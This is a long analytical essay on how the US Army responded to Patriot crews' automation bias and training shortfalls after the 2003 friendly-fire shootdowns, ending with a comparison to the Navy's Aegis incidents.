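Checking a display against a design standard shows whether a person can read it and act on it. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently could do both, but the symbol they acted on was false, and inspecting the symbols and switches would not have revealed that. More automation may even improve the results of such an inspection, because the operator has fewer switches to find.

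Questionnaires have a different weakness. Hawley points out that operators who are unfamiliar with a system's new functions "don't know what they don't know". Even experienced operators may never have seen a rare error. Suppose the software labels one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as a missile. A soldier who has watched 2,000 friendly aircraft has about an 82% chance of never having seen that error, so about eight soldiers on a panel of ten with this experience could honestly report that the labels had always been right.

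The way the Army organised its MANPRINT programme made the change in the operator's job harder to see. The programme had separate branches for human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, safety, health hazards and soldier survivability. A display specialist could find nothing wrong with the displays, and a training specialist could find that the courses covered the listed tasks, without either asking whether those tasks still made up the job. The regulation required the branches to combine their findings but gave them no means of doing so. Testers also classed soldiers' performance as "supportability", separate from the system's performance, which made it easy to treat as secondary.

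Ignorance is only a partial excuse, because specialists had written widely about the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the American cruiser *Vincennes*' shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and an air traffic control system on which the Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion without success. Hawley thinks all three had a good deal in common with Patriot, but he found no mention of them in Patriot's MANPRINT documents.

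### "Training issues" to fix later

According to Hawley, many of the problems of 2003 were starting to show up in earlier test results, but nobody in the MANPRINT community warned about them. The usual response was to call a problem an isolated training issue that the schools or units could fix later, though they mostly never did.

Hawley's own diagnosis puts much of the blame on training, so it was not exactly wrong to call these problems training issues. But anyone who did so, perhaps without meaning to, removed the obligation to fix them. If a test exposes a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to submit a "get well" plan before the equipment can be released, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. After the 2006 test, the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands that run the Army's schools and train its units. It could tell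 them about a training fault, but they did not have to reply.

Hawley's account gives too little detail to judge how clear the early signs were. He does not say how many documents the team read, and he quotes no early test result. A test in the 1990s might have recorded crews accepting false labels, or soldiers fumbling with a new menu. Hindsight is a danger here too, because tests of a complicated weapon produce long lists of complaints, most of which never lead to serious problems. A fairer test would have been to give the same files to people who had never heard of the shootdowns and ask them to rank the problems.

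Hawley's firmest finding is that the available documents contained no discussion of supervisory control or of inadequate training for it. This is compatible with his claim about early signs if the testers recorded symptoms without connecting them. Other researchers could check the finding by reading the same files. But Hawley concedes that people may have noticed these issues without writing about them in those documents.

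He was also criticising his own profession, and writes "we" throughout, which makes the review more credible than a similar complaint from an aggrieved outsider. However, he also blames the manufacturer, the Army's developers and its testers.

### The 2006 test of new software

The Army wrote a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6, largely to correct faults found during the war. Before releasing it, the Army ran a limited user test, in which soldiers operate the new version in the field, and used the test to try out a new fire coordination centre at battalion level. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests and reports on them to Congress every year. According to DOT&E's *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, the test began in August 2006 with simulated battles at Fort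 Bliss. The Army then tested how well Patriot worked with other systems, at a centre in Colorado, and in November it ran the unit continuously on a desert range. There were also three flight tests with live missiles.

Hawley's team took part as the MANPRINT evaluator and watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The soldiers were completing the planned training events, but individuals and crews were not reaching the level of performance those events should have produced. Much of the preparation had little to do with fighting the air battle, which the test was supposed to examine. Standards were low, and soldiers did not learn enough from the reviews after each exercise about what they had done wrong. Hawley and his colleagues had just described the same faults in their report on training.

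In the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. The team also saw conditions that make such mistakes more likely, including dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. These are technical failures, closer to the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado than to crews trusting the system too much. Even a sceptical crew would struggle to identify an aircraft with much of the information missing.

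Hawley doesn't give the number of simulated fratricides or of friendly aircraft that passed through safely. DOT&E's public entry on the test, which appeared under the same title a year later, does not mention fratricides, though it calls Patriot's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles "mixed". The claim that crews repeated the mistakes of 2003 therefore depends on Hawley's account.

The test could not reproduce everything that had gone wrong in 2003. The Army had only one simulator of the kind it needed, so it could feed simulated targets to only one battery at a time. According to Central Command, two batteries made the same mistake in the F/A-18 shootdown and each seemed to confirm the other's error, which cannot happen with one battery. DOT&E also advised the Army to make its simulators model IFF, so presumably they did not yet do this properly. If so, crews in the simulated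 battles lacked one of their usual means of recognising friendly aircraft, and may have shot at more of them than they would have in the field. Hawley does not say in which part of the test the fratricides took place.

### A hollow test

The US Congress's auditors call a test "hollow" if it meets the requirement to hold one but produces little information about the system. Hawley thinks that using an unprepared unit almost guarantees a hollow test, because nobody can tell whether poor results come from the equipment or the soldiers.

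As an invented example, suppose that crews in a test stop 20% of false engagements. The system might show enough information to expose 80% of false targets, with badly trained crews recognising only 25% of those. Or it might expose only 25%, with well-trained crews recognising 80% of those. Perfect training would raise the result to 80% in the first case but only 25% in the second, so the Army would need to know which case applied before deciding whether to spend money on courses or software. Statistical analysis after the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Measuring the soldiers' skill beforehand would help, and Hawley recommends that planners do so.

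Hawley and a colleague, E. W. Frederickson, had already seen this problem in 1990, when they reviewed a sample of the Army's operational tests. They found that poor preparation of the soldiers was among the most common reasons that a test's data could not answer the questions it was meant to answer. Planners often work around poor preparation by restricting or scripting events to suit the soldiers they have. Hawley saw a great deal of this in 2006, and it may well have made the crews look better than they were.

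Hawley says that bad preparation undermined the test as a judgement on the new software, yet he treats the fratricides as a sign that the problems of 2003 remained. These claims are in some tension, but both can hold if the second is kept modest. The test showed that soldiers with ordinary Army preparation, using the new software, could still shoot at friends in simulated battles. It could not show that better training would have prevented this, because no better-trained unit went through the same battles. The result does not favour the 2004 model over its rivals, since almost any theory that blamed the software or the network would also have predicted more such mistakes.

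### The Pentagon's testers on operator expertise

DOT&E's remarks on training depend less on Hawley. In its entry on the 2006 test, the office reported that the new software had increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army's evaluation centre reached the same conclusion in nearly the same words. DOT&E, the centre and Hawley may not have formed this view independently, because Hawley's team supplied the human-factors evaluation and the other two may have drawn on it.

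In a smaller exercise in 2008, Patriot tracked a realistic target representing an anti-radiation missile, the type of threat it had mistaken the Tornado for. DOT&E reported that the operator classified the missile manually and that the exercise exposed procedural errors, which the Army later corrected. DOT&E did not describe the errors.

The user test of the next software version, 6.5, took place between November 2009 and July 2010. This time the Army had two linked simulators and could give the battalion a combined picture from two batteries, as in a real deployment. DOT&E concluded that "Patriot system complexity has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training" and recommended better training. J. Michael Gilmore, who ran DOT&E at the time, made a similar point in a comment that Hawley quoted in Armed Forces Journal.

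Soldiers began testing version 7 in fiscal 2012. According to DOT&E's 2015 entry, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, training "remained inadequate", and the details were in a classified report of April 2013. DOT&E warned that problems from this test could affect version 8 if the Army did not fix them, and repeated the warning in 2016. In the version 8 test, which ran from October 2016 to November 2017, Patriot hit all five of its live targets. But DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, and said the same had been true in the three previous user tests.

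The shortage of expertise appeared in four tests over eleven years, with different software, which is strong evidence that it was not peculiar to one badly prepared unit. It is less clear which tasks the operators could not do. A "complex engagement" might involve an ambiguous aircraft, but it might equally mean a volley of missiles arriving together, with no friendly aircraft present. DOT&E's public remarks on training support the conclusion Hawley's team had reached about expertise, but none mentions excessive trust in the machine, so they neither support nor weaken the team's conclusion about trust.

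Some of the office's other recommendations show how little the tests could reveal about fratricide. In 2005 it had asked the Army to test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft in the air, which would be much closer to conditions over Iraq than tests on a missile range. The recommendation was still open in 2017. The office also wanted targets to be launched without warning, within long windows of time. A crew that knows roughly when to expect a target does not experience the hours of boredom that worried General Vane, so a test with announced launches is almost no use for measuring vigilance.

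DOT&E also asked for test units with a representative range of skill. It apparently did not think the Army was supplying them, though it did not say whether the units tested were better or worse than average. If the Army had been sending its better crews, the rest would probably perform even worse than the results showed.

In 2018 DOT&E reported "long-standing shortfalls" in training and new problems in how soldiers and equipment worked together. It recommended only that the Army fix the new problems. There is little public information after that. DOT&E's 2019 entry covers cybersecurity. In 2020 DOT&E reported that the pandemic had delayed the next user test until March 2022, and did not mention operators' training.

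DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate Patriot entry among the Army's programmes, and DOT&E now describes the weapon as one element of a wider missile defence system. The missing entry doesn't show that training has improved, since a much smaller office will leave many things out of its reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, starting in May 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

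According to the same annual report, surveys are often the only way to learn about operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and about a system's usability. That is reasonable for fatigue, since a soldier can report accurately that he is tired. Hawley objected to using questionnaires as the only evidence of how operators affect the system's performance, because a soldier may have no idea that he would fail to recognize a false target.

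### Twenty-nine soldiers and eight cards

Interviews have the same limitation, but they can show what crews think goes wrong. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for the Army Research Institute. Fifteen were operators from battery and battalion crews, who averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot. Eight were trainers (averaging 13 years) and four were evaluators (10.2 years). The other two, also trainers (6.5 years), answered questions about how an air battle unfolds.

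The researchers first drew up a list of eight problems from published work on supervisory control, including Hawley's, and went over it with staff of the Air Defense Artillery School. Each interview began with a card sort, in which the soldier ranked eight cards, one for each problem, by how much harm the problem could do to the mission, and explained the ranking. The most harmful problem scored 8 and the least harmful 1. The rankings cover 26 participants, because the researchers left out three who worked in communications and launchers.

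| Problem | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
| Inability to put together critical information and maintain situation awareness | 5.6 | 6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 6 |
| Attention fixed on one thing at the expense of the rest | 4.8 | 5 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 | 4 |
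| Trouble identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 | 4 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 |
| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 | 2 |

Automation bias, the last step in the 2004 model, ranked seventh of the eight problems. The gap between it and the top problem, incomplete understanding, is too large to be due to chance. If we treat the 26 soldiers as a random sample, the 95% range for the mean score is about 2.1 to 3.9 for automation bias and about 6.3 to 7.5 for incomplete understanding. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is wider.

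The scores show only how soldiers ranked the eight problems against each other. A soldier who thinks all eight are deadly still has to put one last, so automation bias's score of 3.0 does not mean that crews consider it harmless. Its scores ranged from 1 to 8 and were more spread out than those for any other problem. No card covered vigilance, the subject of Vane's original complaint, although experienced soldiers told the researchers that people rely more on the automation as their attention fades during long shifts.

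Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists in air defence, were the group most worried about bias. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that soldiers who know the system better are more aware of how it can mislead them, but warn that the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

### Why the soldiers and the analysts differ

One possible explanation is that crews cannot see their own bias. A soldier who accepts a wrong label doesn't notice the mistake, and won't remember making one unless someone tells him about it afterwards. The card also defined automation bias as accepting the system's recommendations "without critical thought", which few people would recognise in themselves. The warrant officers' greater concern fits this explanation, since several of them trained or evaluated other people and could see their mistakes. But the warrant officers may simply have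 known more about the machine, which would explain their concern equally well.

The problem may also have shrunk since 2003. Most of the soldiers who ranked automation bias low said their training had constantly stressed its severe consequences in firing decisions, so they would not just go along with the system. Low scores would be expected if the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot before the war and to be wary of it afterwards. But the crews of 2003 were never given the eight cards, so there is no earlier score to compare. An operator with 2.9 years' experience had joined more than a decade after the shootdowns. The most experienced soldiers in the study were less reassured and said operators could still rely on the system too much in ways other than the decision to fire.

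Soldiers who explained their low scores for track identification said that the procedure has several people check a track, so no one has to identify it alone. According to Central Command, several people did check the track before the 2 April 2003 shootdown and agreed on what it was.

The third explanation removes most of the conflict. A soldier who does not know how Patriot arrives at a label, or how an equipment fault can distort it, has no reason to doubt the label. He will seem to trust the machine blindly when he only lacks the knowledge to question it. In that case incomplete understanding causes automation bias, and a soldier could sensibly rank incomplete understanding at the top and automation bias near the bottom. Drzymala and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Their interviews suggested that bias can come from missing knowledge as well as from a failure to think.

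Soldiers' accounts of how they learned the system make this plausible. They told the researchers that much of their knowledge came from studying it on their own, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to a Patriot. Learning to interpret what the system was doing, especially in bad conditions, took far longer than getting a certificate. When asked which one skill would help most, soldiers named knowledge of the system most often, followed closely by critical thinking. Their answers also agree with DOT&E's complaints about expertise, which were based on watching crews perform, not on crews' opinions of themselves.

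Which explanation is right affects what the Army should teach. If ignorance is the cause, teaching soldiers where the software goes wrong should do more good than warning them about automation bias in general, which doesn't help them decide which track to doubt.

The twenty-nine interviews can't show which of the three explanations is right, and all three could be partly true. Researchers might learn more by testing crews on their knowledge of the system, asking them how likely they were to accept a false label, and then running them through simulated battles that included false labels. If the crews who knew the most caught the most false labels, lack of knowledge would seem to be the main problem. If crews accepted far more false labels than they had predicted, regardless of how much they knew, the soldiers' low ranking of automation bias would be part of the problem.

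## How the Army received the recommendations

Hawley's team gave Major General Vane two recommendations when it briefed him in October 2004. The first was to re-examine the roles of Patriot's computers and operators, and how batteries worked with higher headquarters, so that soldiers, not the machine, would really decide whether to fire. The second was to develop better crews and reconsider how much expertise people need "to operate such a lethal system on the modern battlefield".

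The team deliberately chose the word "expertise" over "training". Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal that expertise meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, which takes expert coaching, the right on-the-job experience and, above all, time. The Army could have answered a call for more training by running more of the old drills.

A programme office could carry out much of the first recommendation by changing software and equipment, but the second depended on schools, unit commanders and the officials who decide how long a soldier stays in a job.

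### The Defense Science Board's advice

The phrase about a lethal system came from the Army's own board of inquiry, so some of the advice Vane received repeated his own service's, now with psychological research to support it. The Defense Science Board gave similar advice in a classified report, from which Hawley and Mares quote two unclassified extracts. The Board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and away from a fully automated one. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", meaning events that nobody had warned them about.

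Hawley says that the Defense Science Board's report came a month after his briefing and reinforced his team's conclusions. But according to the task force's public summary, it finished its work in June 2004, four months before the briefing, and nobody from Hawley's laboratory is listed among the people who briefed it. Because the task force appears to have reached its conclusions independently, its agreement with Hawley's team is stronger evidence than his wording suggests.

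The two groups shared at least one source, Colonel Rob Jassey. He was the Army's capability manager for Patriot and represented the system's users to its developers. He briefed the task force on the friendly-fire incidents in October 2003 and on training in March 2004, and later asked Hawley's team to continue its work. The Board also heard from Army and Air Force investigators, so it had the Army's own account of what had gone wrong, although it reached its view without Hawley.

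Hawley quotes only the Board's advice that matches his own. In its summary, the Board first called for repairs to the IFF system and better data sharing between air defence systems, and it suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. A working IFF reply might have saved the Tornado no matter how much the Patriot crew trusted their computer.

### Support from the top

Senior air defence officers welcomed the work. After the first phase, Jassey asked for two longer reports, one on design and one on training, to show the air defence community "what right looks like". Vane then left Fort Bliss for another post. His successor, Robert Lennox, heard the results in late summer 2005 and extended the project for at least another year so the analysts could help put selected results into practice. The follow-on work lasted five years.

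Neither general could carry out all the recommendations alone. Fort Bliss housed the air defence school, but Hawley notes that changes to unit training had to go through other major commands. Rules about postings applied across the Army.

### The fire coordination centre

The most ambitious change was the Army's plan to add a fire coordination centre, with a fuller picture of the airspace, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, the centre would become what Hawley called the "trigger-puller" for Patriot units. He took the plan as a tacit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job.

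Hawley said the centre could succeed only if it gave its staff the extra awareness they needed to make more accurate decisions, and did so in time. If consulting the centre took ten seconds, a crew with a minute to decide would have 50 seconds left, but a crew with the ten seconds that Hawley gives for the Tornado engagement would have no time left.

The centre would also have needed working communications and better information. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its battalion, so a centre at the battalion could have done little to help. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the battalion examined the false track and confirmed it. More people looking at the same radar data might have made the same mistake, though data from a different kind of sensor could have exposed it.

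The Army tried out the centre in the 2006 field test, in which crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Hawley does not separate the centre's effect from that of the other changes in the test. In 2017 he reported that the Army had changed Patriot's chain of command and control to add oversight of engagement decisions. He did not name the centre, so it is unclear whether it ever took over the decision to fire.

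Some of the oversight came from the Air Force, which in 2017 still had the authority to approve any Patriot shot, much as it had after the F/A-18 was lost. Such a rule can prevent fratricide without making the crew better at supervising the machine.

### Weapon Safe

Weapon Safe replaced the improvised practice of leaving launchers on standby. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so a launcher can be ready without the computer being able to fire it on its own.

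Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the control had the same operational effect as standby "but without the downside". He did not say what the downside was, though the F/A-18 shootdown suggests an answer. With Weapon Safe on, the tactical director's order would only have readied the launchers. But if Central Command was right that the battalion ordered the launch, somebody would presumably have given consent as well. Weapon Safe would also have made no difference in the Tornado shootdown if the crew that fired was already in semi-automatic mode.

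Semi-automatic mode also requires approval, and Hawley does not explain how Weapon Safe differs from it. In Weapon Safe, the computer presumably still does the fast preparatory work of automatic mode and leaves only the last step to a person. That would make it better suited to ballistic missiles than semi-automatic mode, though a commander might still not want to use it in a mass attack.

Weapon Safe is the clearest case of the Army acting on the first recommendation, because it gave crews a specific control. The second recommendation was still just as urgent. Hawley recalls his "mild surprise" that design changes kept creating new training needs, since they altered how crews used the system.

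### Replaying 2003

The Army also changed crew training. By 2017, according to Hawley, training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors encouraged trainees to query the system and showed them how to confirm or reject its label for a track. He thought the most important change might be that the Army now accepted that the system was not always right. Soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed also recalled training on the dangers of automation bias.

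Querying works when the system holds information that contradicts its own label, such as the track's speed. It helps less when the radar data are false, as they may have been in the F/A-18 case, because the crew is then checking the label against the same false data that produced it.

Hawley and Mares pointed out as early as 2007 that replaying old incidents has limits, because the surprises of 2003 belonged to a larger class and the next war will produce different ones. They cite Sidney Dekker's warning that practicing unusual problems is not a complete remedy if trainees assume the few cases they have seen cover the whole range.

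Every trainee has heard about the famous shootdowns, so using one in training would hardly surprise them. To follow the Board's advice properly, trainers would have to keep inventing new faults and keep them secret from the crews. Hawley's 2017 report on field tests suggests the problem remained. He says incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met something they had not seen or trained for.

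### The trial with 5-52 Air Defense Artillery

The most direct attempt to act on the second recommendation was a training trial with an operational battalion, 5-52 Air Defense Artillery. *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (Hawley et al., 2007) describes the trial.

It addressed a gap in the middle of a crew's training. Patriot units practised at home on a training function built into the equipment, and could then go to a special facility that simulated the outside links they would have in war. But staff there often found that visiting crews needed remedial training before they could use the facility's more advanced features. Hawley's team thought the built-in function was poorly suited to developing expertise, particularly at this middle stage.

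The team and the air defence school assembled stand-alone training equipment, prototype lessons and soldiers who were expert at the job to act as instructors. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the most important part was deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on hard cases chosen to stretch a skill, with expert feedback each time.

Hawley and Mares had set out the steps earlier that year. Trainers start from an analysis of the job and list the skills it requires. They write events into a simulated battle to make the crew use a particular skill, and decide beforehand what performance is acceptable. If the crew falls short, the instructor works out why, explains it at once and lets the crew try again.

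A crew first practises ordinary battles, in which things are what they seem, until it handles them reliably. Hawley and Mares call this routine expertise. The instructor then adds ambiguity and novelty, so that the crew has to notice when its usual response no longer fits. Hawley and Mares call this adaptive expertise, and they expected it to develop "as a natural consequence" of following this simple strategy for long enough. They gave no evidence for that from Patriot crews, and ten years later Hawley was much less confident of it.

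The trial was meant to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the results were "positive" on all three counts. His article does not include scores, the number of crews or a comparison with crews trained in the usual way.

"Positive" is hard to interpret because the team that designed the training also reported on its success, and soldiers can enjoy a course without getting better at rejecting false targets. Even a careful trial in a single battalion would have struggled to measure the benefit. Suppose six crews trained the new way and six the old way, and each then faced ten unfamiliar false targets. If the new crews correctly rejected 36 of their 60 and the old crews 24, the improvement would be 20 percentage points. Even an improvement that large would be barely detectable, because the 95%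 confidence interval would run from about 2 to 38 points. The interval would be wider still if crews differed much from one another.

According to Hawley, the air defence community "warmed considerably" to stand-alone training equipment, and units became able to acquire it. But there was little follow-up on deliberate practice, which he considered the most important part of the reform.

The Army probably did more about equipment than about deliberate practice because it could buy, deliver and count simulators. Deliberate practice needs expert instructors week after week, and a unit that keeps losing its experienced soldiers will have few of them. Without an instructor, a crew on the new equipment plays through battles with nobody to correct it, which is one of the faults the team had already found in Patriot training. Hawley objected that decades of military research had shown that the design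 of the teaching often mattered more than the realism of the simulator.

### Pressure to release the software

The second recommendation also suffered a setback in the argument over the new software after the 2006 test. The sponsors of the software asked for a conditional release, which would put the software into service with a promise to fix it later. Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support this. In their request, he says, the sponsors mostly ignored the crews' problems and made the usual claim that "all is well with the system".

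There was a reasonable case for releasing the software. It corrected many of the technical faults of 2003, and every month of delay left units with the older version. If it halved the rate of false missile labels, friendly pilots might well be safer with it even if Patriot crews had learned nothing new. Hawley worried that the promised fixes would never come, because similar problems from earlier tests and from the war had still not been addressed.

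A release that also required better training would have met both concerns, but the independent evaluator could not demand it. It seemed to Hawley that only the Army's operations staff, known as the G3, could.

Hawley does not record the final decision on the release. He repeats a remark credited to General Eric Shinseki, a former Army chief of staff, that a lesson is not learned until something changes as a result. Until then, Hawley adds, people have only "observed" it.

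### Why the hardest changes stalled

Hawley used the engineer Kim Vicente's five-step ladder to explain what was happening. The bottom step is the physical design of equipment. The steps above it are, in order, the information people work with, the roles within a crew, the organisation's culture and staffing, and policy, budgets and regulations. The higher steps are harder to change. Hawley wrote in 2007 that problems on the top two steps were already holding back solutions lower down.

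Later events fit the ladder fairly well. By 2011 the Army had added a control to the weapon and made new simulators available to units. By 2017 it had added new incidents to old courses, but it had not substantially lengthened the courses, adopted the new teaching methods or kept crews in place for longer. This does not prove the conclusion, because Hawley both drew it and reported most of the results.

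Even changes to the equipment could come too late. In 2017 Hawley described military development as an "irreversible waterfall". Officials fix the requirements, engineers build to them, and thorough testing with soldiers comes near the end. By then there is rarely time or money to divide the work differently between people and machine. A control such as Weapon Safe can still be added to a finished system, but giving operators more points at which to influence an engagement would probably require rewriting the underlying logic.

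The Army's personnel rules were set high in its hierarchy, and Hawley said in 2017 that they were still moving crews too soon. In Armed Forces Journal he had blamed "administrative convenience" and high-level bureaucratic concerns. That is a little unfair to the personnel system, which has to fill posts across the Army and give soldiers the varied experience they need for promotion. Four years at a Patriot console might hold back a good operator's career unless the Army rewarded him for staying.

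The constant moves also undermined the new way of teaching. In the earlier illustration, a soldier spent 24 months at the console, nine of them as an expert. If his unit used him as an instructor for half of those nine months, his crew would have an expert in his seat only 19% of the time, down from 38%, so the unit would have to weaken its current crews to train better ones.

### Three verdicts

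Hawley became more pessimistic about the reforms over ten years. In 2007 he wrote that the situation was "not all gloom and doom" and that beneficial changes were "in the offing". He expected soldiers to be better prepared for the next two software tests, and training in schools and units to be revised to emphasise deliberate practice over drills. He called the trial with 5-52 a tentative first step.

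The two tests are a partial check on that forecast. The second ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. The Pentagon's testers found operators' training inadequate after both, though the soldiers may have been better prepared than those of 2006.

By 2011 Hawley could point to real progress on the first recommendation. On the second, he wrote in Armed Forces Journal, "We keep doing what we have always done." He quoted a 2003 Defense Science Board report on military training in general, which predicted that reform would be slow because the bureaucracy would not let it happen.

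In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot makes mistakes, adding oversight and improving the content of training. He called the reliance on rote drills "partially corrected" and thought the Army still had "a long way to go" on the length, methods and standards of training. His team had asked in 2004 for soldiers who could effectively supervise the machine, but in 2017 he wrote that reliable supervision of a complex automated system was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

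If that is right, the Army could have carried out both recommendations in full and still had some shootdowns, which weakens any claim that it had a complete solution and chose not to use it. The unfinished reforms could still have been worth completing, since a crew that catches half of all false targets is far better than one that catches a tenth.

All three verdicts come from the man who proposed the reforms, and he published them as his own views, not the Army's. The Army's own record is mixed. Its generals extended his project and its evaluators agreed that crews needed more expertise, but by his account the request to release the software gave little weight to the crews' problems. Outsiders who looked at the same question mostly supported him, and DOT&E was still criticising Patriot training a year after his last verdict.

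### The Integrated Battle Command System

When the Defense Science Board reported, the Pentagon planned to turn Patriot into a new system, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, by about 2015. The Board expected the new system's three radars and links to other weapons to give crews a much better picture. Patriot was still in service after that date, and the Army looked to another project, the Integrated Battle Command System, to connect its air defences.

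Anthony Behrens, an Army colonel who had commanded a Patriot battery in the 2003 invasion, later led a battalion as it took on testing the new system. In *Joint Air and Missile Defense Mission Command*, Behrens (2018) writes that the system is meant to integrate sensors, weapons and command. He also admits that in 2018, making different services' air defences work together still depended largely on dedicated operators and leaders.

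An integrated command system could help with the isolation that contributed to the Tornado shootdown. A battery that can see another radar's track might notice that its own label is wrong. Hawley had included such a system among the hopeful developments of 2007, but in the same year Hawley and Mares warned that integrated air defence would probably make the operator's job even more demanding. Crews would have to know which reports were independent of one another. This seems to have gone wrong in the F/A-18 engagement, even though only two batteries were involved.

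The Army's progress as of 2026 is uncertain because Hawley's 2017 verdict and Behrens's 2018 description are out of date, and DOT&E has published little about Patriot crews since. The most useful evidence would be the current length of the operators' courses, the average time a soldier spends at the console, and the number of false targets that crews using the new command system catch when they haven't been warned to expect any.

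## Comparison with the Navy's Aegis and rival explanations

The US Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, another automated air defence system. If Army culture and training made crews trust Patriot too much, as Hawley's team concluded, a service that ran a similar system differently should have had different problems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the two services in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found that the Army tended to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy tended to favour people's. They inferred that an organisation can introduce automation bias, or reduce it, through doctrine, training and certification.

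### How the two services ran their systems

Crews of both systems can identify tracks by hand, and Aegis has equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. But Aegis divides automatic identification into separate sets of rules, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. An Aegis crew can, for example, have the computer send IFF queries automatically within a chosen area without letting it decide which tracks are hostile. Hawley complained that Patriot lacked such fine control, so some of the difference between the services may come from equipment rather than attitudes.

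In a 2002 field manual, the Army told crews that automatic engagement was Patriot's default mode. It had advised against automatic mode when it first fielded the system, so it had reversed its advice by the year before the war. The manual is independent evidence for Hawley's account of that change. But the Army's stated reason for the default was that ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide, so the manual does not show that crews learned never to question a label.

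Kahn and colleagues rely largely on Hawley, the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry for the rest of their case against the Army, so they add little independent support. In his best-known sentence, Hawley wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Kahn and colleagues misquote him as saying this of a "semi-automatic system", which is a stronger claim because it implies that requiring a person's approval makes no difference.

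On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and can still do so manually when the system is in an automatic mode. The evidence about Navy training comes from a single manual from 1991. It warns sailors that the IFF equipment may not be working and advises them to get aircraft to the contact. But it also says they must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A crew that followed this advice might well have fired at the Tornado.

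### How well the cases match

Kahn and colleagues call Patriot and Aegis very similar, but their operators had quite different jobs. The table compares the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado with the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

| | Patriot battery, 2003 | USS *Vincennes*, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Defend troops against ballistic missiles, and itself against anti-radiation missiles | Defend the ship against aircraft and missiles while fighting gunboats |
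| Time to decide | About a minute, or under ten seconds according to Hawley | About four minutes |
| People | Three in the shelter, with a poor link to battalion | Several sailors identifying tracks, within a much larger crew |
| Senior person | An officer who could have qualified after eight months | A Navy captain |

The Navy had the advantage in time, numbers and rank. If Aegis crews had a better safety record, any of these advantages might explain it, regardless of what the Navy had taught them about trusting machines. Kahn and colleagues do not compare seniority or say how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system has tracked.

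Without that figure, the two fatal Patriot shootdowns and one fatal Aegis shootdown they count provide almost no evidence about which service was safer. If the two systems had watched equal numbers of aircraft and were equally dangerous, three accidents would split two to one, in one direction or the other, 75% of the time. Even if all three had involved Patriot, a split that uneven would occur by chance 25% of the time.

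### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, although Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing.

The *Vincennes* shootdown weakens the argument that more human control would have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. The ship had a senior officer in command, more people than a Patriot battery and several minutes to decide, and its computer had the right information. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people who have learned to be sceptical of a machine can still misinterpret it, particularly under stress. But the manual they cite for the Navy's scepticism came out three years after that shootdown, so it is poor evidence of how the *Vincennes*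 crew had trained.

The crew may not have distrusted Aegis at all. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a political scientist's study of software in military accidents, attributes much of the problem to the display. It did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that he had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers reasonably objected that the screen had little room, operators already had a lot to read, and the radar's height measurements might be too imprecise.

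Another possibility, proposed in a 1992 thesis by the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received correct information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. If she was right, the crew erred partly by trusting that the number still referred to the same aircraft. The *Vincennes* case would then resemble the Patriot cases more than it first appears to, because in each the crew could see what the computer displayed but not how it had arrived at it.

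### The *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). One missile shot down a jet, and its two aviators ejected. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the ship had the latest version of Aegis.

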